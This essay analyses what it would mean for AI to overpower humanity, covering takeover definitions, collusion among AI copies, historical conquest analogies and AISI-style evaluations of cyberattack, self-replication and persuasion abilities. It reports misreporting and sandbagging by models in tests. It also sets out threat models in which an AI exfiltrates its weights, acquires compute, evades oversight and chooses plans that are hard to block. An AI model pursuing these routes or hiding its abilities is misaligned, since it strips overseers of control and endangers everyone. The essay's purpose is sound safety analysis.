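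*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post, recommends focusing on "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills include predicting people and groups, persuading them, building coalitions, and gathering resources under plans that last for years. Many other skills are unnecessary because an AI can pay people to do tasks it can't do itself, such as physically solving a Rubik's Cube.

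In the post, whether an AI is strategically superhuman depends partly on its resources. When a reader objected that a small agent on a laptop with little money would be no threat, the author replied that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman unless it can act as effectively as the most capable human groups. The post also claims that AI won't pose an existential risk before there are agents with human-level strategic ability. That seems too confident, because a mediocre strategist with an unusually destructive weapon could be more dangerous than a brilliant one without it.

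### Overwhelming superintelligence

An "overwhelming superintelligence" is an AI so much more intelligent than humanity as a whole that it could outthink everyone strategically. The term came out of a dispute about how to use the word "superintelligence". Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an AI that far surpasses people in all domains and outperforms their collective expertise, while others use the word for systems only somewhat better than the best individuals. The forum writer who proposed the longer term wanted a name clumsy enough that people would not use it for weaker systems. The writer also worried about AI that could quickly turn itself into an overwhelming superintelligence.

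One critic replied that an AI doesn't have to be smarter than humanity to overwhelm it, because the outcome also depends on the quality of people's countermeasures. The writer saw this as an advantage of the term "superintelligence", since people can avoid being overwhelmed either by not building such an AI or by making civilisation more robust. The critic answered that the term was then the wrong one, because an AI could pose a serious risk of takeover without being superintelligent. The writer explained that the term was meant for an AI so intelligent that people could keep up only by changing just as radically, for example by enhancing their own intelligence or by using other powerful AI very carefully.

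The critic is right about the wording, because better computer security could stop an AI from being overwhelming without making it less intelligent. The writer's explanation avoids this problem by describing an AI far too capable for any realistic human defence to stop, but most disputes about the near future concern weaker systems.

The critic also distinguished an AI that people cannot control from one that could build an uncontrollable AI. Little would help against the first, but people could still stop the second by denying it the chips, money and time it would need. One participant thought that moderately superintelligent systems could very probably build far stronger ones within months or years if they had or could steal enough resources, but perhaps not if their resources were extremely limited. Under the full definition, both systems could meet the same threshold if they started with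 many resources, but only the uncontrollable one would meet it if it started with few.

### Takeover, independence and extinction

One definition of "takeover-capable AI" requires the AI to have more than a 25 per cent chance of taking over if it tried and nobody else had powerful AI. A critic objected that whether a system qualifies depends mostly on that assumption about rivals. If only one company or hostile country had today's AI, it could use its lead to develop much stronger AI, so today's systems might already qualify.

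Another definition from the same author calls an AI takeover-capable if plausible action against known human-controlled institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. This definition depends on the world's defences as much as on the AI, and it is useful to governments because it identifies the point at which even aggressive action might come too late. The critic asked what plausible action could stop a large country from developing powerful AI in the long run, and the author answered that a delay would count as success.

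The critic suggested measuring danger by how much the risk of takeover would rise if AI developers learned six months from now, rather than today, which systems were too dangerous to deploy. The threshold might be a doubling of the risk. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent would count, which seems reasonable, but so would a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 per cent, so the definition also needs a minimum level of risk.

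"Independence-gaining" AI could obtain energy, build computers and pursue its goals without further help from people. How intelligent it needs to be depends on its equipment. It might do intellectual work for money and order circuit boards by post, but with nineteenth-century technology it would have to mine coal and build a steam engine to power a mechanical computer. The forum user jrincayc is fairly certain that an accident with such an AI was possible by 2010, and perhaps as early as 1985. If so, independence would require surprisingly little computing power, but it is hard to infer much from 1985 computers without a program that could achieve it. Independence also doesn't imply the ability to overpower humanity, since an AI on the Moon could be fully independent and still have no way of defeating anyone on Earth.

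"Minimum viable extinction" refers to an AI that could destroy all of humanity if it wanted to, whether or not the AI itself would survive. Whether an AI meets this definition depends partly on human defenses, so the same AI might no longer meet it if people built shelters or learned to produce vaccines faster. The person who proposed the term thought this ability would be hard to measure, especially if the AI did not want anyone to know.

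| Term | What the AI must be able to do | What the term describes |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | dominate the world | the AI and the world's defences |
| Efficient | perform so well that human advice can't help | the AI's skill compared with people's |
| Strongly superhuman | perform far above human level | the AI's skill compared with people's |
| Strategically superhuman | act more effectively than the best human groups | the AI, its resources and its rivals |
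| Overwhelming superintelligence | outthink all of humanity | mainly the AI |
| Takeover-capable | take over despite plausible intervention | the AI and the world's defences |
| Independence-gaining | sustain itself without human help | the AI and its equipment |
| Minimum viable extinction | kill everyone | worded as the AI alone, but depends on defences |

*The Problem*, an essay about the danger of superintelligence, defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. If military capacity means military strength and not just skill at planning wars, the AI must already have weapons or access to them, and it is almost true by definition that it could overpower people. But then even excellent test results wouldn't be enough to conclude that a program is a superintelligence.

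### Which AI, and which part of humanity

Many copies of an AI may be dangerous together even if a single copy is harmless. Cold Takes compares AI systems as a group with "all of us combined", and *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* refers to "an AI or set of AIs". If one copy had a 1 per cent chance of taking over and 100 copies each made an independent attempt, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, because copies share the same weaknesses, so a defence that stops one may stop them all, and because the first failure would alert people. But copies that worked together could divide up a plan that no single copy could carry out.

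The number of copies of an AI matters less than how well they can coordinate. The word "copy" is also ambiguous, because it could mean one line of reasoning, one company's system or one set of trained weights. Anyone claiming that AI could overpower humanity should specify which systems are on the AI's side and how they can communicate.

Humanity also rarely acts as one side. An AI smarter than any person, but not smarter than everyone together, might win if people used only a small part of their combined strength against it. It might also find human allies. For instance, a government or a group of the AI's developers could use it to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats AI takeover and mechanisms that concentrate power as separate challenges. If the human allies could later dismiss the AI, the case can reasonably be classed as people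 using a new tool to overpower other people.

The hardest question is whether the humans in the comparison should be allowed to use AI. A reader of *Not all capabilities will be created equal* pointed out that if humans become stronger by using AI, the threshold for being strategically superhuman keeps rising, and AI might never cross it, however powerful it became. The author accepted this in principle but expected that an AI could also use most of the same improvements. Exceptions might include devices that connect brains to computers.

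Any claim that an AI could overpower humanity should specify a date, because an AI that could overpower the world of 2026 might be unable to overpower the better-equipped world of 2030. It also matters which AI people rely on. If a city guards its water supply with copies of the attacking AI, those copies may defend the supply or help the attacker. People's AI should count as part of their defenses only to the extent that they have good reason to expect it to stay on their side.

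Cold Takes addresses the objection that if many companies and governments have AI, a balance of power might stop any one system from taking over. This works only if the systems would oppose one another. Ten rival systems could block each other's attempts to take over, or they could agree to divide the world among themselves and leave people with nothing.

### Extinction, control and dependence

Specifying what counts as a takeover is as hard as specifying the opponents AI would face. Cotra considered forecasting when AI systems could take over the world if they worked together. She thought this would be more direct than forecasting self-sufficient AI but "much more confusing", partly because it is unclear what counts as takeover.

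Extinction is the clearest outcome, but an AI able to cause it might not be able to rule the world, and vice versa. An AI might kill everyone by releasing a disease, then shut down when its power failed. Another might rule the world for centuries but be unable to kill the last people hiding in remote places, or unwilling because it needed workers. An AI would have to be self-sufficient to survive human extinction, but Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

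An AI that depended on people could still control them, as human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. But this dependence would give people a way to resist. When Cotra and Lee discussed AI that directs workers through earpieces, Lee did not expect people to put up with it. If the AI needed tens of millions of workers, a general strike could defeat it, unless it could punish strikers or prevent them from organising.

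A claim about loss of control should also specify how long the loss lasts. If people had a 5 per cent chance each year of regaining control, the AI would have only about an 8 per cent chance of still being in control after 50 years. For the AI to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, the yearly chance of losing control would have to be about 0.1 per cent. Permanent control is therefore much harder to achieve than a successful coup. An EA Forum post suggests for a similar reason that domination may be much harder than destruction, because it might require an AI to be safe from every existing and future attack.

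Humanity may also lose control without a fight. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that even if AI develops gradually and things go fairly well at first, ordinary humans and most of their interests will probably die out within a few decades. People might hand over one decision after another because AI improved each one, until they could no longer take any back. One commenter in a discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* warned that a lawful and peaceful takeover is not necessarily voluntary.

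If people lose control to an AI without resisting, whether it overpowered them depends on what would have happened if they had resisted. An AI that kept them from noticing until no response could work did overpower them. If they could have stopped the process but never tried, the AI was not able to overpower them, even though they ended up just as powerless. Preventing an AI from being able to overpower humanity would therefore not be enough to keep people in control.

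*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) has one premise about the full disempowerment of humanity and another that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Because the premises are separate, someone can believe that AI will take control and still expect it to treat people well. The author put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

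### From automated production to takeover

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also ties takeover to an economic milestone, AI supremacy in AI production, which is reached when removing humans from that production would raise output. She argues that taking over the world would then be "trivial" for AI systems that wanted to. Because making chips, robots and power stations takes such varied skills, she expects AI at that point to be supreme in practically any physical contest whose result an outside observer could judge, such as blowing something up or sending it into space. By then, she says, every country would rely entirely on an automated military.

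An AI that is good at production would plausibly have good physical skills too, but wars also depend on how an enemy behaves. Mining, for example, does not require predicting an opponent's plans. An AI might therefore run every mine and factory better than people and still have weaknesses in war that a prepared opponent could exploit.

The step to automated militaries is a prediction about what governments will do. A country that kept people in command of its weapons might lose to one that didn't, which is a strong reason to automate. But governments could also agree to keep people in command, or accept slower armed forces because they feared losing control of faster ones. Even if humans only slow production down, a government may value them in its army because they can refuse an order.

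If every military were automated, AI systems that all cooperated could easily take over, because people would have no armed forces of their own. Takeover would be much harder if the American and Chinese systems were loyal to their governments or hostile to each other. Cotra's conclusion follows if AI systems command the armies and coordinate with each other, and AI supremacy in production makes both conditions more likely without guaranteeing either.

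### Cortés and Pizarro

People who think AI could overpower humanity with only a modest advantage often point to the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. One version of the argument is that a few hundred men conquered a large empire without reinforcements, and that this was not a fluke because it happened twice.

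Neither Cortés nor Pizarro won with his original force alone. In 1520 Cortés won over most of a larger Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him, and Pizarro also received reinforcements. Most of the soldiers who besieged Tenochtitlan were indigenous enemies of the Aztecs, especially from Tlaxcala. Smallpox had already killed many people in the city, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Atahualpa, the Inca ruler, had just won a civil war against his half-brother, and many subjects of the Incas later fought for the Spanish.

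Some of the Spanish advantages were large. The Spanish had steel weapons, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, none of which their opponents had, and they were far less vulnerable to smallpox. The two famous successes are also a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528. Only four of the roughly 300 men he took inland survived.

The cases are still good evidence that an invader does not need to be more intelligent than its opponents, and that comparing the sizes of the two sides at the start can be very misleading. Cortés turned many of his potential opponents into allies, and an AI that could offer money, technology or revenge on a rival might do the same.

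The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas are much weaker evidence about an AI without comparable weapons or luck. Cortés did not plan the smallpox epidemic, and nobody knows whether he would have won without it. People would also know more about an AI they had built than the Aztecs knew about Spain, although the AI could have learned a great deal about people from their writing. Time also matters. Inca rebels learned to use captured Spanish horses and weapons and held out in the mountains until 1572, but by then the Spanish had far more men in Peru than the 168 who had captured Atahualpa.

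## What tests can show about overpowering

Historical conquests are an uncertain guide to what an AI could do, so it would help to test the AI itself. But a successful takeover would happen at most once, so nobody could measure how often it works. Failed attempts would also reveal little, because an AI with a 26 per cent chance of success at each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. The attempts would also differ, because people would strengthen their defences after the first one. The most important problem is that a full trial would itself be the harm, and people who lost control of the world in it could not start again.

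Smaller trials avoid the harm, but the AI doesn't face the same opposition as it would in a real takeover attempt. Researchers could let an AI compete with volunteers for control of a simulated country, for example, but the volunteers would know it was a game, and the simulation would include only the defences its designers had thought of. Evaluators therefore test abilities that an AI would probably need for a takeover. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, tracks such abilities as precursors to a loss of control.

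### Breaking into a company's network

In the simplest cyber tests, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a single target. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

A real attack requires many such steps in a row. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts and about 18 in the seven that failed. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

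AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10, and chance alone could explain the difference. But the later version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not, so a real improvement is more likely than those two scores suggest.

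Both networks were easier targets than many real ones because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each of 32 steps and stopped the attack as soon as they noticed one. A model that never made a mistake would then complete the attack only 19 per cent of the time. If the chance were 1 per cent, the model would succeed 72 per cent of the time. A model with a high score on an undefended network could have either success rate on a defended one.

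AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had solved the network in every completed run.

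| Network | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

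The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 74 to 100 per cent for the model's success rate, on this network only. Twelve attacks on one simulated company are much weaker evidence than one attack on each of twelve companies would be. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though no login details. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what ordinary users could get the models to do.

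AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because the models did original security research of a kind AISI had not seen before. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is more cautious. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI and Haigh can both be right, because a model could have abilities that the test did not reveal and still do worse against people actively defending a network.

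Another evaluator's results suggest that the abilities most useful against an active opponent may be improving more slowly. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on individual network attack tasks, up from 94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. It scored 52 per cent on evasion, up from 51. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

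METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack that breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The breach is evidence about one company's defences, not humanity's.

### Copying itself

An AI would be harder to switch off if it could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. AISI's *RepliBench* divides this into four abilities:

- obtaining its own weights, the numbers that define a trained model
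- obtaining money or computing power
- installing itself on new machines
- keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control

Twenty evaluations test these abilities in a closed environment, using simulated versions of outside services where possible. In the first results, the best of seven models scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20. However, a task counted as a success if at least one of ten attempts worked. If attempts are independent, a model with a 7 per cent chance of success on each would score above 50 per cent. An AI might get ten tries at opening an account with a cloud provider, but perhaps only one at leaving a guarded data centre unnoticed.

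AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models had exceeded 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. AISI cautions that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. They were best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves elsewhere and stay there. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. These results predate all models released in 2026, so they may greatly understate what current models can do.

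AISI claims that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate itself, provided that AISI has correctly identified what replication requires. It does not claim that a model that passes every test could replicate. Failure is therefore more informative than success, but only if the model was trying. In the first tests, some models claimed to have finished without doing anything, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. AISI has also confirmed that models can deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", when told to, though it had not caught any model doing so during its ordinary tests. Still, an AI that planned a takeover would have a reason to hide its abilities, so a failed test would be less reassuring for such an AI than for other systems.

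### Persuading people

An AI that could win people over might not need to break into anything to overpower humanity. Evaluators could test how persuasive an AI is by having it compete with debate champions at changing people's minds, and with professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

That would be an impressive result, because debate champions and canvassers are probably much better at persuasion than most people. The donations would be stronger evidence than a questionnaire, since people can easily report a change of mind that doesn't affect what they do. An AI could also hold millions of conversations at once, so its effect on an election might be larger than a comparison with individual canvassers would suggest.

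But an officer who hands an AI control of weapons risks far more than someone who gives to charity. The officer also has colleagues to consult and orders to follow, and a political campaign has opponents who answer its arguments. If an AI became known for manipulating people, they might stop listening to it or ask another AI for advice. A test that measures individual donations could show that an AI is unusually persuasive, but not how a society would respond once it knew what the AI was trying to do.

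### Developers' thresholds

AI companies use tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They define their thresholds by specific abilities and harms and don't use the word "overpower". The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

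According to Constantin, AISI said its results on Zero Energy support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which may contradict AISI's conclusion, depending on what "hardened" means. AISI uses the word for a network with strong security controls but no human team defending it, while someone else might require a team that watches for intruders and responds. The two evaluators could therefore agree about everything the model did and still disagree about whether it meets the threshold.

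Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to the idea of overpowering. One threshold in its 2025 version concerns a model that understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. A model reaches the threshold if, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. This is a much lower bar than being able to defeat humanity, because a company may be unable to rule out even an unlikely outcome. The framework also doesn't specify whether human control means the company's control over one system or everyone's control over the world.

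A low bar makes sense for an early warning, as it does for companies' thresholds for automated AI research, because developers need time to add safeguards before an AI could overpower anyone. They can also test before release whether a model breaks into a network. But with a low bar, reaching the Critical level is only weak evidence that a model could overpower humanity. Staying below that level doesn't prove that a model is safe either, since an AI might rely mainly on persuasion or on weapons it already controlled.

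### From components to the whole

Suppose a takeover plan requires three independent steps and the AI has a 0.6 chance of completing each. The chance that the plan works is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. If the AI instead has three independent routes to the same goal, each with a 0.2 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. An AI that would probably fail on each route might therefore have a better overall chance than one that would probably complete each step, because it needs only one route to work.

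The same improvement can also matter much more to one plan than to another. Suppose better persuasion raises an AI's chance of winning over any given official from 10 to 30 per cent, independently of the others. A plan that needs help from any one of ten officials goes from 65 to 97 per cent likely to work. A plan that needs all ten goes from one chance in 10 billion to about 6 in a million, which is a much larger relative improvement, but the plan would still almost certainly fail.

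These calculations assume independence, which is rarely justified. If only the chances of the individual parts are known, the overall chance can lie anywhere in a wide range:

| Plan | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three necessary steps, 0.6 each | 0 | 0.216 | 0.6 |
| Three alternative routes, 0.2 each | 0.2 | 0.488 | 0.6 |

The first plan's chance of success would be 0.6 if all three steps depended on the same skill, so that an AI able to complete one could complete them all. The plan would never work if success at any two steps always alerted people in time to prevent the third. The chance that at least one of the alternative routes works falls to 0.2 if whatever blocks one also blocks the others. It rises to 0.6 if no two routes would ever work in the same circumstances.

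Tests of whole sequences avoid some of this guesswork. The results on The Last Ones measure how often a model completed all 32 steps, whether or not the steps were independent. They also show how tests of single steps can mislead. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finished 3 attempts in 10 would have to succeed at each step 96.3 per cent of the time, and one that finished 6 in 10 would have to succeed 98.4 per cent of the time. An evaluator who tested each model on 100 single steps would expect about four failures from the first and two from the second, and might well conclude that the models were equally good.

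A list of routes may also be incomplete. AISI planted no way into Zero Energy, but the models found paths anyway. If evaluators overlooked a fourth independent route with a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one works would be 0.59 instead of 0.488. The list of necessary steps can be wrong too. An AI that cannot pass a bank's identity check might pay someone to open an account, and an AI that its developer already runs on thousands of machines may not need to copy itself. Failing a component test therefore rules out only the plans that depend on that component.

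An AI's chance of success also depends on what people do, which the tests so far mostly leave out. The full definition of overpowering assumes humanity makes its best realistic response, which would concentrate on the weakest part of the AI's plan. If people reduce the AI's chance at one of three necessary steps from 0.6 to 0.1, the plan's chance falls from 0.216 to 0.036. If they block one of three alternative routes, the AI still has a 0.36 chance through the other two. Defenders therefore gain most from finding a step that every route requires, such as keeping the AI's own computers running, and protecting people's ability to block that step.

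Better tests could replace some of the assumptions with measurements. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test models on Zero Energy from outside the network as well as from inside. That would measure how often a model both gets in and takes over, without assuming that the two are independent. AISI also intends to add active defences to its simulated networks, which would show how well a model copes with opponents who respond. But no simulated company can show how often control of computer networks would lead to control of governments and armies, so estimates of that would still depend on judgement.
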